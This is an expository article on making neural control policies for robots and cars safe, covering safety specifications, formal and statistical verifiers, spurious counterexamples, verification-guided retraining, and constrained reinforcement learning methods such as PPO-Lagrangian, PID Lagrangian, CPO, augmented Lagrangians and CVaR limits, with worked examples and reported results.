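# Training neural control policies for safety with feedback from formal verification

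## Policies, safety specifications and what a verifier returns

A neural control policy is a neural network that controls a machine by taking in its current state, such as the position and speed of a car or the tilt of a drone, and outputting the next action. Engineers usually train the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, mostly in a simulator, and adjusts the network towards those that earned more reward. This can produce very capable policies, but a high score over many trial runs does not prove how the policy will behave in a run that was never tried.

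Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. A verifier takes a system and a safety specification, which states precisely what must never happen (or must happen) from a given set of start states over a given number of steps. It either proves that the system meets the specification or reports where it could not. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes how these methods came to robotics from software, where a model checker explores every execution of a program and, if the check fails, returns a trace that leads to the fault. Learned policies have usually been trained first and verified afterwards, but a growing group of methods combines the two steps by returning the failures a verifier finds to the learner.

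### The closed loop

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) defines control as a repeated cycle. At step t, the policy π reads the state sₜ and computes an action, aₜ = π(sₜ). The plant, meaning the machine and its surroundings, then moves to a new state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), where the function f is called the dynamics. Other formulations add a disturbance for wind or sensor noise, or let the policy draw its action at random. A run is one sequence of states and actions from a start state onwards, and the horizon H is the number of steps over which behaviour counts.

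For a car driving straight at a wall, the state is the car's distance to the wall and its speed, the action is how hard it brakes or accelerates, and the dynamics are the laws of motion.

After each step the learner receives a reward, a number the designer has chosen to express the task. The return is the sum of rewards over one run, often with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor, and the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest average return. A high return is weak evidence of safety. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined decision-tree policies for cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. None of the policies with near-maximal return passed verification over 200 steps, and for one of them the proof reached only 27 steps. Some of that shortfall may come from imprecision in the verifier, but whatever its cause, it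 did not show in the returns.

### Three kinds of safety requirement

Let S₀ be the set of start states and U the set of unsafe states. Three requirements then recur throughout the literature:

1. Every run is safe: for every s₀ in S₀ and every t ≤ H, the state sₜ lies outside U. This is a hard constraint.
2. The average cost is low: each step carries a cost c(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ 0, and the expected sum of costs over a run is at most d. This is an expected-cost constraint.
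3. Violations are rare: the probability that sₜ enters U at any step up to H is at most ε. The literature calls this a chance constraint.

The first requirement needs only a set of start states. The other two need a probability distribution over start states and disturbances, and their meaning depends on that distribution. When ε is zero, the third requirement is nearly the same as the first, except that it does not cover runs that have probability zero.

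An invented example shows how a limit on average cost differs from a limit on the probability of violation. The horizon is 200 steps, each step in the unsafe region has a cost of 1, the average cost may be at most d = 1, and the permitted violation probability is ε = 5%.

| Policy | Behaviour | Average cost | Runs with a violation | Every run safe | Average at most 1 | Probability at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
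| A | Every run clips the unsafe region for one step | 1 | 100% | no | yes | no |
| B | One run in 50 spends 100 steps there | 2 | 2% | no | no | yes |
| C | One run in 1,000 spends 100 steps there | 0.1 | 0.1% | no | yes | yes |

Policy A meets the average limit although all its runs break the rule. Policy C does very well on both statistical measures, but a hard constraint still rules it out. Policy A may be acceptable if the unsafe region is a patch of rough ground, but none of the policies is acceptable if the region is the inside of a wall.

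*SteinGate* (2026), which presents a training method aimed at rare bad outcomes, objects to limits on average cost because a policy can balance a few catastrophic runs against many safe ones. In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) give a small decision problem in which the limit on average cost is 0.5 and the best permitted policy chooses with equal probability between a harmless action and a costly one. A hard constraint would forbid the costly action, and the policy would lose the reward that comes with it. Whether that is a flaw in hard constraints or in average limits depends on what the cost represents.

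The second and third requirements are linked by an inequality that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The probability of ever entering U is at most the expected number of steps spent in U. A designer who wants at most 5% of runs to fail can therefore require an average of at most 0.05 unsafe steps per run. This limit is stricter than necessary. Policy B fails in only 2% of runs, yet its average number of unsafe steps is 40 times this limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handle both constraints in one algorithm and also stress that they are not equivalent, even though a suitable limit on the average can imply the limit on the probability.

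Expected cost is still popular because it has the same mathematical form as expected return. A learner can subtract the cost, weighted by an adjustable Lagrange multiplier, from the reward and otherwise train as usual. Chance constraints are harder to handle. According to *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), they depend on how the cost is distributed around a threshold, so a small error in the model can push enough probability across it to make an acceptable policy unacceptable.

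Claims of "high probability" also need checking because the probability may not refer to single runs. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability over the randomness of learning, that the expected cost stays below the limit, but single runs may still exceed it.

### What goes into a verifier and what comes out

An exact solver for neural networks examines one pass through the network. It takes the network, a set X of allowed inputs, a set Y of forbidden outputs and a time limit. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that measures distances with a laser scanner and can go forward, left or right. When an obstacle is straight ahead, X contains every sensor reading within a small error of the true one, and Y contains every output in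 which "forward" scores highest. The solver searches for an input in X whose output falls in Y. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the property holds. If time runs out, it returns "unknown".

The yearly competition for these tools uses the same three answers. Under the scoring rule in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers run the network on each submitted counterexample to check that it breaks the property. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network computes with rounded ones, so their results can differ slightly. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output meets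 the condition for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

Some tools return more than a single point. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the NNV tool can construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property. This set is more useful to a learner than a single point, because training can draw many examples from it. But a one-pass check does not include the dynamics f, so it cannot show where a sequence of individually reasonable actions leads.

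A reachability verifier does include the dynamics. It takes in the policy, a model of f, the start set S₀, the unsafe set U and the horizon H. Then it pushes the whole set of possible states forward one step at a time:

Sₜ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s in Sₜ }.

If no Sₜ touches U up to step H, the first of the three requirements holds. If one does, the verifier reports the step and the region of overlap. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, also enclose the states the machine passes through between the policy's decisions, since a car can hit something between those decisions.

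Statistical verifiers need no equations. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) describes one that takes a simulator that can draw random scenarios (a start state plus a sequence of disturbances), a yes-or-no test for violations, a tolerated violation probability ε and a tolerated risk δ of a wrong conclusion. It returns a set of scenarios in which the policy failed. If the set is empty, the probability of a violation is at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − δ. This is the third requirement with a margin for statistical error. The result applies only to the distribution from which the simulator drew, and a violation rarer than ε may still exist. Falsification also searches for failing runs, but it gives no guarantee when it finds none.

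The three types of verifier check different properties, and none of them checks a policy's average cost, which researchers usually estimate by running the policy many times and taking the mean.

### Over-approximation and spurious counterexamples

A reachable set can have a complicated shape, so reachability verifiers compute a simpler set that contains it, called an over-approximation. This could be a box with an interval for each state variable. If the larger set avoids U, the true set does too, so the verdict "safe" is a proof. If the larger set touches U, the overlap may lie entirely in the part that the approximation added. In that case, the reported violation is a spurious counterexample, meaning one that the real system can never produce.

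The effect appears even when the state is a single number. Let the dynamics be sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ and the policy aₜ = −sₜ/2, so that the state halves at every step. The start set is the interval from −1 to 1, and any state beyond 1.2 in either direction is unsafe. The true reachable set after one step runs from −0.5 to 0.5. A verifier that bounds the policy and the dynamics separately takes a state between −1 and 1 and an action between −0.5 and 0.5, and adds the two ranges to get −1.5 to 1.5, so it reports a violation at the first step. The separate bounds omit the fact that the action always moves the state towards zero. The error also compounds. After ten steps the computed bound is about ±58, while the true state lies within ±0.001.

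Splitting the start set at 0 fixes this. For states between 0 and 1, the action lies between −0.5 and 0, and the sum between −0.5 and 1. For states between −1 and 0, the sum lies between −1 and 0.5. Together the two ranges cover −1 to 1, which is within the safe limits. This is also the start set, so the same argument applies to every later step, and the proof holds for an unlimited horizon. Kresse and colleagues use such a fixed point as their criterion for safety without a time limit.

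Systematic splitting is called branch and bound. The verifier in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) splits both the network's internal cases and the ranges over which it approximates the dynamics, until it has proved every part or found a counterexample in one. The drawback is that it may have to check many parts.

An over-approximation can also occasionally prove a violation, when it lies wholly inside U. More often, it only partly overlaps U, and the natural test is to simulate the system from a state in the suspect region. A run that enters U proves a violation, but a safe run is inconclusive because the region contains infinitely many other states.

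A proof here is always about a model. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a model of highway driving is free of collisions for trips of any length. When they checked two networks trained in the simulator that came with the task, they found many counterexamples. They traced part of the problem to inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulator, which was the only source of physics the networks could learn from.

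### Why no verifier answers every question

Even one pass through a network is hard to check exactly. The common ReLU unit leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so each unit has two cases. If a verifier can't tell in advance which case applies to 50 of the units, there can be 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Good solvers skip most of them, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case.

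Schilling and Zimmermann prove that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide, for every network and every plant, whether the closed loop ever reaches a given set of states. Their proof uses a two-counter machine, a minimal computer that can add one to a counter, subtract one, and jump to another instruction if a counter is zero. It relies on the known result that no algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it will stop. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that computes one step of the machine, and a plant that only copies the network's output into the next state. Running the loop therefore runs the machine, and reaching the target set means that the machine has stopped. The problem is thus undecidable even with a plant this simple and a single start state.

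Practical verifiers compromise by fixing the horizon, accepting "unknown" as an answer, or looking for a sufficient condition such as the fixed point above. But Akinwande and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the best solvers for nonlinear closed loops still could not handle the network sizes and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

### Train, verify, collect, retrain

A policy that fails verification is not fit to deploy, but Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, write that verification after training usually provides no way to improve it. Training and verification both take a lot of computation, so starting again and hoping the next policy passes is inefficient. The loop that addresses this has four steps: train a policy, verify it, collect the counterexamples if it fails, and use them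 to change the training or the policy before verifying again.

The guarantee comes entirely from the last verification, so the learner may use any heuristic, and a bad one can only waste time. In general, the loop is not guaranteed to terminate. Retraining changes a network everywhere at once, so fixing a failure in one region can cause one in another, and Kresse and colleagues point out that repair by fine-tuning does not guarantee progress.

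Feedback can enter at five places. The simplest is the set of training scenarios. In SMC-ES, Curcio and colleagues add each failing scenario to a finite list and restart the optimisation over the longer list. A second is the choice of start states. König and colleagues begin about half of the new training runs in regions that lead to a violation, and the rest in the ordinary start set so that the policy does not lose abilities it already had.

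Feedback can also go into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In the one-number example, the computed bound of 1.5 exceeds the safe limit by 0.3, which training can treat as an error to reduce. This favours policies that are easy to verify as well as safe. A fourth place for feedback is the constraints, either as a limit on a penalty, enforced with an adjustable weight, or as an explicit rule about which actions the policy may take in a region. Finally, the feedback may change the policy directly. Kresse and colleagues divide the state space into cells with one action each and replace the action only in the cells that cause problems.

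A spurious counterexample can enter training through any of these routes. The policy then learns to avoid a danger that does not exist, which may lower its return.

### The braking car

The example of the car and the wall shows how long before a crash a policy must learn to act differently. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the deceleration, which gives 400/10 = 40 m.

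Suppose the verifier returns a counterexample in which the car is 30 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. This state doesn't violate the specification, which forbids only contact with the wall. But even full braking over 30 m reduces v² from 400 to 400 − 2 · 5 · 30 = 100, so the car hits the wall at 10 m/s. The state therefore belongs to what Kresse and colleagues call the losing set, the states from which an unsafe state is eventually unavoidable. For this car, that set contains every state whose distance to the wall is less than v²/10.

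Training from the 30 m state would therefore teach the policy very little about avoiding collisions, since every choice from there ends in one. If the policy acts ten times a second, the car covers 2 m per step at this speed, so the last state from which it could still stop is five steps earlier, at 40 m. If the verifier flags only the contact itself and the car never braked, that state is 20 steps before the flagged one. A car that needs half a second to react travels another 10 m before braking, so it must decide to brake at 50 m. The model of Prebet and colleagues includes both a maximum reaction time and a minimum guaranteed braking force.

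A filter that checks only one step ahead has the same problem. At 41 m, holding the speed brings the car to 39 m, which is not a collision, so the filter allows the action. But from 39 m the car can no longer avoid hitting the wall. To prevent this, the filter would need the whole losing set, which is easy to write down for one car and one wall but intractable to compute for most other systems.

The 30 m counterexample might also be spurious. Suppose that at some step the car could be either 30 m away at 15 m/s or 45 m away at 20 m/s. Its stopping distances would be 22.5 m and 40 m, so it could stop in time in both cases. But the smallest box containing both states also contains a car 30 m away at 20 m/s, which could not. It is worth checking whether any real run reaches that state before changing the policy because of it.

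If one does, useful training starts are somewhat beyond 40 m, where only braking at once avoids the wall. Starts much further back are less useful because at 200 m, for example, almost any single action is still safe, and the few steps that decide the outcome are again a small part of each run.

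## Constrained reinforcement learning with Lagrange multipliers

The most common way to build a safety requirement into training is to limit the average amount of unsafe behavior and adjust the penalty for exceeding that limit, called the Lagrange multiplier, as the policy learns. This method doesn't use a verifier, so it never proves that the policy is safe. But several methods that do use a verifier include the same adjustable penalty, and researchers usually compare the rest against this method.

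### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It takes the familiar states, actions, rewards and discount factor (γ, between 0 and 1) and adds the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) also includes an expected-cost constraint, so the task is to

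maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish et al., 2026) traces the model to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Altman showed that a finite CMDP always has an optimal policy that does not change over time, though it may have to choose some actions at random to use up the cost limit exactly. For a small problem with known transition probabilities, linear programming finds this policy. The unknowns are the frequencies with which the policy visits each state-action pair, and both the return and the cost are weighted sums of these frequencies.

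Robots have far too many states for that, so most methods work with the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed multiplier λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Each unit of cost lowers the objective as much as losing λ units of return. If λ is too low, the best policy breaks the limit, and if it is too high, the policy gives up reward to keep the cost further below the limit than required. Training therefore has to find λ as well as the policy.

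### PPO-Lagrangian, one update at a time

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. PPO-Lagrangian adds the cost and the multiplier. In the version that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy many times and record every reward and cost.
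2. Average the total cost per run to estimate J_C, and set λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.
3. Use two critics, networks that predict the future reward and the future cost from a given state, to compute two advantages for each action taken. The reward advantage A_r is how much more return the action brings than the policy's average from that state, and the cost advantage A_c is how much more cost.
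4. Combine them as A = (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ), and change the policy so that actions with positive A become more likely and the others less likely.

PPO limits the last step using the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. Once the ratio is outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction set by the sign of A, moving it further does not improve the objective. Some implementations apply this clipping to reward and cost separately and then combine the results. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the step size steady when λ is large. Two critics are better than a single critic for r − λc, which would have to relearn its predictions whenever λ changed.

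Suppose the cost limit is d = 25, the current multiplier is λ = 0.5 and η = 0.02. If a batch of runs has an average cost of 40, the multiplier rises to 0.5 + 0.02 · 15 = 0.8. For an action that cuts across a hazard, with A_r = 2 and A_c = 3, this lowers the combined advantage from (2 − 1.5)/1.5 = 0.33 to (2 − 2.4)/1.8 = −0.22, so PPO makes the action less likely instead of more likely. If the next batch has an average cost of 20, the multiplier falls to 0.7, and the action's combined advantage is still slightly negative, at −0.06.

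### Oscillation and PID control

The multiplier in this scheme is a running sum of past violations. It rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as the policy becomes safe. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier slowly falls, and the cost climbs past the limit again. Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations or a slow return from overshoot in most of the tasks they tried from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots move to a goal among hazards.

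Engineers know this behaviour from integral control, in which a correction depends only on the accumulated error. The usual remedy is PID control, which adds a term proportional to the current error and a term for its rate of change (the derivative). Stooke and colleagues compute the multiplier as

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂),

where Δ = J_C − d is the current violation, I is the sum of past violations (never below zero), ∂ is the increase in cost since the last round (zero if the cost fell), and the three K's are constants. With K_P = K_D = 0 this is the ordinary method.

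Suppose the limit is again 25, with K_I = 0.02 and K_P = K_D = 0.05. The cost has just risen from 30 to 40, and the accumulated violation, including this round, is 25. The ordinary multiplier would be 0.5, while the PID multiplier is 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. If the cost then drops to 24, the ordinary multiplier falls only to 0.48, but the PID multiplier falls at once to 0.43 because the cost is no longer rising or above the limit.

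In the experiments, the proportional term damped the oscillations for a four-legged robot at cost limits from 50 to 200, and the derivative term removed the overshoot. Increasing K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but it lowered the return because the multiplier jumped between extremes and left the policy little time to learn the task. All these improvements concern the average cost during training. They reduce the number of bad policies produced before the final one, but do not change what the constraint means.

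### The trust-region step of CPO

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, enforces the limit at every update instead of waiting for a price to adapt. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) set out the step in *AutoCost*. From the current policy πₖ, CPO looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward advantage, subject to two conditions:

J_C(πₖ) + (1/(1 − γ)) · average A_c ≤ d, and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

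The averages are over states that πₖ visits and actions that π would choose there. D measures how much the two policies differ. Policies with D ≤ δ form the trust region, where data from the old policy still give a fair estimate of the new one. With γ = 0.99, a current discounted cost of 22 and a limit of 25, the new policy's average cost advantage can be at most (1 − 0.99)(25 − 22) = 0.03. If the current cost is 40, the average must be −0.15 or lower. When no policy in the trust region achieves this, CPO updates the policy only to reduce the cost.

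According to Stooke and colleagues, constrained policy optimization (CPO) in theory nearly satisfies the limit at every iteration, but each update requires a slow line search. They also cite an earlier comparison in Safety Gym by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in which the simpler Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better.

### What the zero-duality-gap theorem proves

Let P* be the highest return of any policy that meets the limit, and let D* be the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of max_π L(π, λ). D* can't be lower than P*, because the term −λ(J_C − d) is never negative for a policy that meets the limit. The difference D* − P* is the duality gap. If it is positive, no value of λ makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one.

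*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, since the return is not a concave function of the policy. The proof uses the visiting frequencies from the linear program. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, some policy produces exactly that average, and its return and cost are the same weighted averages of theirs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the limit, which together with Slater's condition makes the gap zero.

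The theorem covers the set of all randomised policies. For networks that can imitate any policy to within an error ε, Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss in performance by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. They add that most networks in use cannot imitate every policy, because they output only the mean of the action and sometimes its variance. Their convergence proof also assumes that the learner comes close to the best policy for each value of the multipliers. In a small grid world, where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability, the duality gap vanished when a shortest-path algorithm found the best policy exactly. The gap shrank more slowly when the learner took single gradient steps, and it grew when the policy could distinguish only coarse blocks of the grid.

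The theorem also depends on the assumption that the dynamics are known. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval and the policy must satisfy its constraint in the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive unless the interval is a single point. The theorem therefore does not cover specifications with worst-case disturbances, which are common in verification.

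*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right multipliers. That holds for the optimal value, but the right multiplier does not always produce the right policy. In an invented one-step problem, a safe action has no reward and no cost, and a risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on expected cost is 0.5, and the policy chooses the risky action with probability p, so the Lagrangian is L = p − λ(p − 0.5). The best permitted policy has p = 0.5 and a return of 0.5. At λ = 1 the Lagrangian is also 0.5, so there is no duality gap, but it has that value for every p and so does not identify the best policy. At λ = 0.99 the best choice is p = 1, and at λ = 1.01 it is p = 0. A learner that maximises L while adjusting λ will swing between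 these two policies, and only their average matches the correct p = 0.5.

### The augmented Lagrangian

A quadratic penalty removes the swing. Write Cᵢ = J_Cᵢ − dᵢ for the violation of the i-th limit. The augmented Lagrangian is

h = J − Σᵢ(λᵢCᵢ + μCᵢ²/2),

where μ > 0 is a fixed penalty weight. Take a single constraint with J = 100, λ = 2, μ = 0.4 and a violation of C = 5. The linear term is 10 and the quadratic term 0.4 · 25/2 = 5, so h = 85. The price of a little more cost is λ + μC = 4, twice what it is at the limit. It reacts immediately to the size of the violation, before λ has had time to change.

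In the one-step problem, let μ = 2 and λ = 0.8, which is too low. Without the quadratic term, the best choice is p = 1. With it, h is highest where 0.2 − 2(p − 0.5) = 0, at p = 0.6. The classical update then adds μC = 0.2 to the multiplier, raising it to exactly 1, where the best choice is p = 0.5. With the quadratic term, an error in the multiplier causes only a moderate error in the policy.

The formula as written suits an equality constraint. With an upper limit, it would reward a very safe policy for causing more cost, because the effective multiplier λ + μC becomes negative. In the first example, it is −2 at C = −10. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore squares only the positive part of C. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stops the penalty where the effective multiplier reaches zero, which is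 at C = −5 in this example.

The usual guarantees for Lagrangian training apply to a mixture of all the policies that training produced, from which the user would draw one at random for each run. If half of those policies have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 50, the mixture meets a limit of 25, but about half of the runs use a policy with twice the permitted cost. In practice people deploy the final policy, which these guarantees do not cover. Lu and colleagues prove that with the augmented Lagrangian, the final policy comes within ε of the best return and within ε of the limit. For problems small enough to store in a table, and for a simple class of policies called log-linear, the number of gradient evaluations grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error can take 64 times as many. They have no such theorem for neural networks. On continuous control tasks, their method performed about as well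 as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

PPO-EAL combines the one-sided penalty with PPO's clipped updates and adds a derivative term to the multiplier update, much as in PID control. Ding and colleagues prove that, near the optimal multipliers, a large enough finite μ ensures that any policy that meets the limits and is a stationary point of the augmented Lagrangian also satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. In the experiments, they set μ to the multiplier's step size rather than using the theorem's threshold, and describe it as a mild regulariser. When they raised μ to 50 or 100 times that value, the policies broke some limits.

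The hardest simulated task used to test PPO-EAL was controlling a four-legged robot that could exceed its limits on joint position, speed and torque in at most 1%, 0.1% and 0.005% of samples, respectively. Ordinary PPO exceeded the position limit in 8.3% of samples. PPO-EAL with the derivative term met all three limits and earned a reward of 27.59, about 2% more than the older PPO-Lagrangian, which also met all three and earned 27.07. These figures come from one random seed. Over five seeds, PPO-EAL with the derivative term clearly met every limit in two, narrowly missed one limit in another and failed in the remaining two. Without the derivative term, it clearly succeeded only with the original seed.

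On a real robot arm that fits a gear onto a shaft, PPO-EAL succeeded in 80% of 20 trials and PPO in 30%. The training constraint was that contact force exceed 15 N in fewer than 0.2% of samples. In successful trials, the average peak force was 53.4 N with PPO, 28.7 N with PPO-EAL, and 21.5 N with PPO-EAL and the derivative term. Even the lowest of these is well above 15 N. Ding and colleagues call the constraints soft and plan to add a shield, a runtime component that overrides unsafe actions.

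### Turning a temporal-logic rule into a cost

A cost that depends only on the present state cannot express a rule about the order of events, such as "stay out of the blue zone until you have visited the green one". Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such rules because it adds operators such as G (always), F (eventually) and U (until) to ordinary logic. "Never collide" becomes G ¬collision, and the rule about the zones becomes ¬blue U green. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) converts such formulas into costs for a method called PPO-LTL.

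A program first translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur. For the zone rule, the automaton needs three states: "green not yet visited", "green visited" and "rule broken". At every step, the simulator outputs which facts are true, and the automaton updates its state. If the robot enters blue while the automaton is in its first state, a monitor emits a cost whose size depends on the rule's weight. Being in blue after a visit to green incurs no cost. The policy's input includes the automaton's state so that the policy can distinguish these cases. Each rule has its own cost, limit and multiplier, and training continues as in PPO-Lagrangian.

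"Eventually" has to be handled differently, because a finite run can never refute it. Zhang and colleagues keep the cost high until the goal is reached. For "always", the translation weakens the rule. G ¬collision forbids every collision, but after the conversion the learner only has to keep the average weighted cost below a limit.

In the driving simulator CARLA, with three random seeds, the collision rate fell from 0.262 with PPO to 0.143 with PPO-LTL under a strict limit. A looser limit gave a collision rate of 0.170 and raised route completion from 1.3% to 23.6%. It is hard to credit the temporal rules with the higher completion rate, because a variant that penalised only collisions completed 26.9% of the routes. That variant had a collision rate of 0.193, and its results varied greatly between seeds. In a simpler environment with coloured zones, PPO hit walls in 3.7% of cases and the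 two versions of PPO-LTL in 4.3% and 4.7%. The monitors added little training time, about 4% in the simpler environment and less than 1% in CARLA.

### Rare disasters and a limit of zero

The multiplier update depends on a batch of runs only through its average cost. Suppose that 99 of 100 runs have no cost and that in the last one the robot spends all 1,000 steps in a hazard, at a cost of 1 per step. The average cost is 10. With a limit of 25 and η = 0.02, the multiplier falls by 0.3 despite the bad run, so the next policy update penalizes hazards less. The cost critic does learn from the bad run, but the multiplier that scales the critic's influence on the policy is falling toward zero.

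Setting d = 0 makes the expected-cost constraint almost a hard one, since costs can't be negative. But then J_C − d is never negative either, so the update can't lower λ, and every accidental violation during exploration raises it permanently. As λ grows, the reward's weight in the combined advantage, 1/(1 + λ), shrinks towards zero. PID control helps only partly, since its accumulated term has the same problem.

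Slater's condition also fails, because no policy can have a cost below zero. The zero-duality-gap theorem then no longer applies, and there may be no finite multiplier that enforces the limit. For example, let the action be a number a between 0 and 1 with reward a and cost a². Only a = 0 meets a limit of zero. But for any multiplier λ above 0.5, the best action is a = 1/(2λ), which is 0.05 at λ = 10. Increasing λ further makes the violation smaller but never eliminates it.

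He, Zhao and Liu found that both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO still violated a limit of zero in Safety Gym after training had converged. When they tried negative limits, PPO-Lagrangian hardly changed. CPO reached zero violations at a limit of −1 but lost much of its reward, because it optimized only for the constraint. They next replaced the yes-or-no cost with one that penalized every movement towards the nearest hazard. PPO-Lagrangian then came close to zero violations with a satisfactory reward, but CPO's reward fell sharply.

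AutoCost uses evolutionary search to find an additional cost function. Each candidate is a network with 41 parameters that takes the robot's hazard sensor readings as input and outputs a cost to add to the original one. For each of the 50 candidates in a generation, the search trains one policy with CPO and one with PPO-Lagrangian, a total of 100 complete training runs, and measures how often the trained policies violate the original constraint. It keeps the best 10% of candidates and randomly changes their parameters to produce the next generation. Once more than 10% of the candidates reach zero violations, the search selects among them for reward.

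The best-performing cost function also penalizes the robot in a buffer around each hazard, so the policy gets the signal while it can still avoid the hazard. The policies never reduced the combined cost to zero, but their violations occurred in the buffer and they stayed out of the hazard. A buffer set by hand at three times the usual margin also led to zero hazard violations, but the policies earned less reward.

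The same function also worked for other tasks, obstacles and a wheeled robot without a new search. With a four-legged robot, it worked only for PPO-Lagrangian, since CPO learned nothing useful there with or without it. The reward was usually lower with the extra cost. "Zero violations" means that He, Zhao and Liu observed none in their test runs. Even 1,000 independent runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about one in 330. AutoCost resembles the closed loop in that failures of the finished policy change the next round of training, but it finds those failures by simulation instead of formal verification.

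### Verification only after training

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a policy under a stricter constraint than a limit on average cost, then checked it with a verifier. In simulation, a small wheeled robot had to cross a 10 m by 10 m arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. The policy chose the robot's forward and turning speeds based on 20 distance readings from a laser scanner, the distance and direction of the goal, and its previous action. Each step within 0.5 m of an obstacle incurred a cost of 1, and a distance below 0.4 m counted as a collision.

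Their method, VIA, limits the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. In the batch with one disastrous run among 100, the average cost was 10 overall but 100 across the worst ten runs, so a limit on CVaR would detect the disaster. The cost critic predicts the whole distribution of future cost to estimate CVaR, and the policy receives its remaining cost budget as an extra input. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, but as a simplification, its update compares the limit with the average cost plus an estimate of the 90% quantile, which differs from the CVaR.

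After training, the tool POLAR computed guaranteed bounds, for each visited state, on the two speeds the policy could choose if every input was wrong by up to 0.01. The researchers then took the lowest, middle and highest value of each speed, simulated all nine combinations for one control interval, and called the state safe if none led to a collision. The safety rate is the share of states that passed. VIA's policy network had only 26 units per hidden layer to keep this analysis feasible, and the check still took 2.5 seconds per state.

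| Method | Constraint in training | Reached goal | Collided | Average cost | Safety rate, all runs | Safety rate, runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | none | 76.7% | 15.0% | – | 98.4% | 85.2% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | average cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| RCPO | average cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% | 88.1% |
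| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% | 87.2% |
| VIA | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% | 94.4% |

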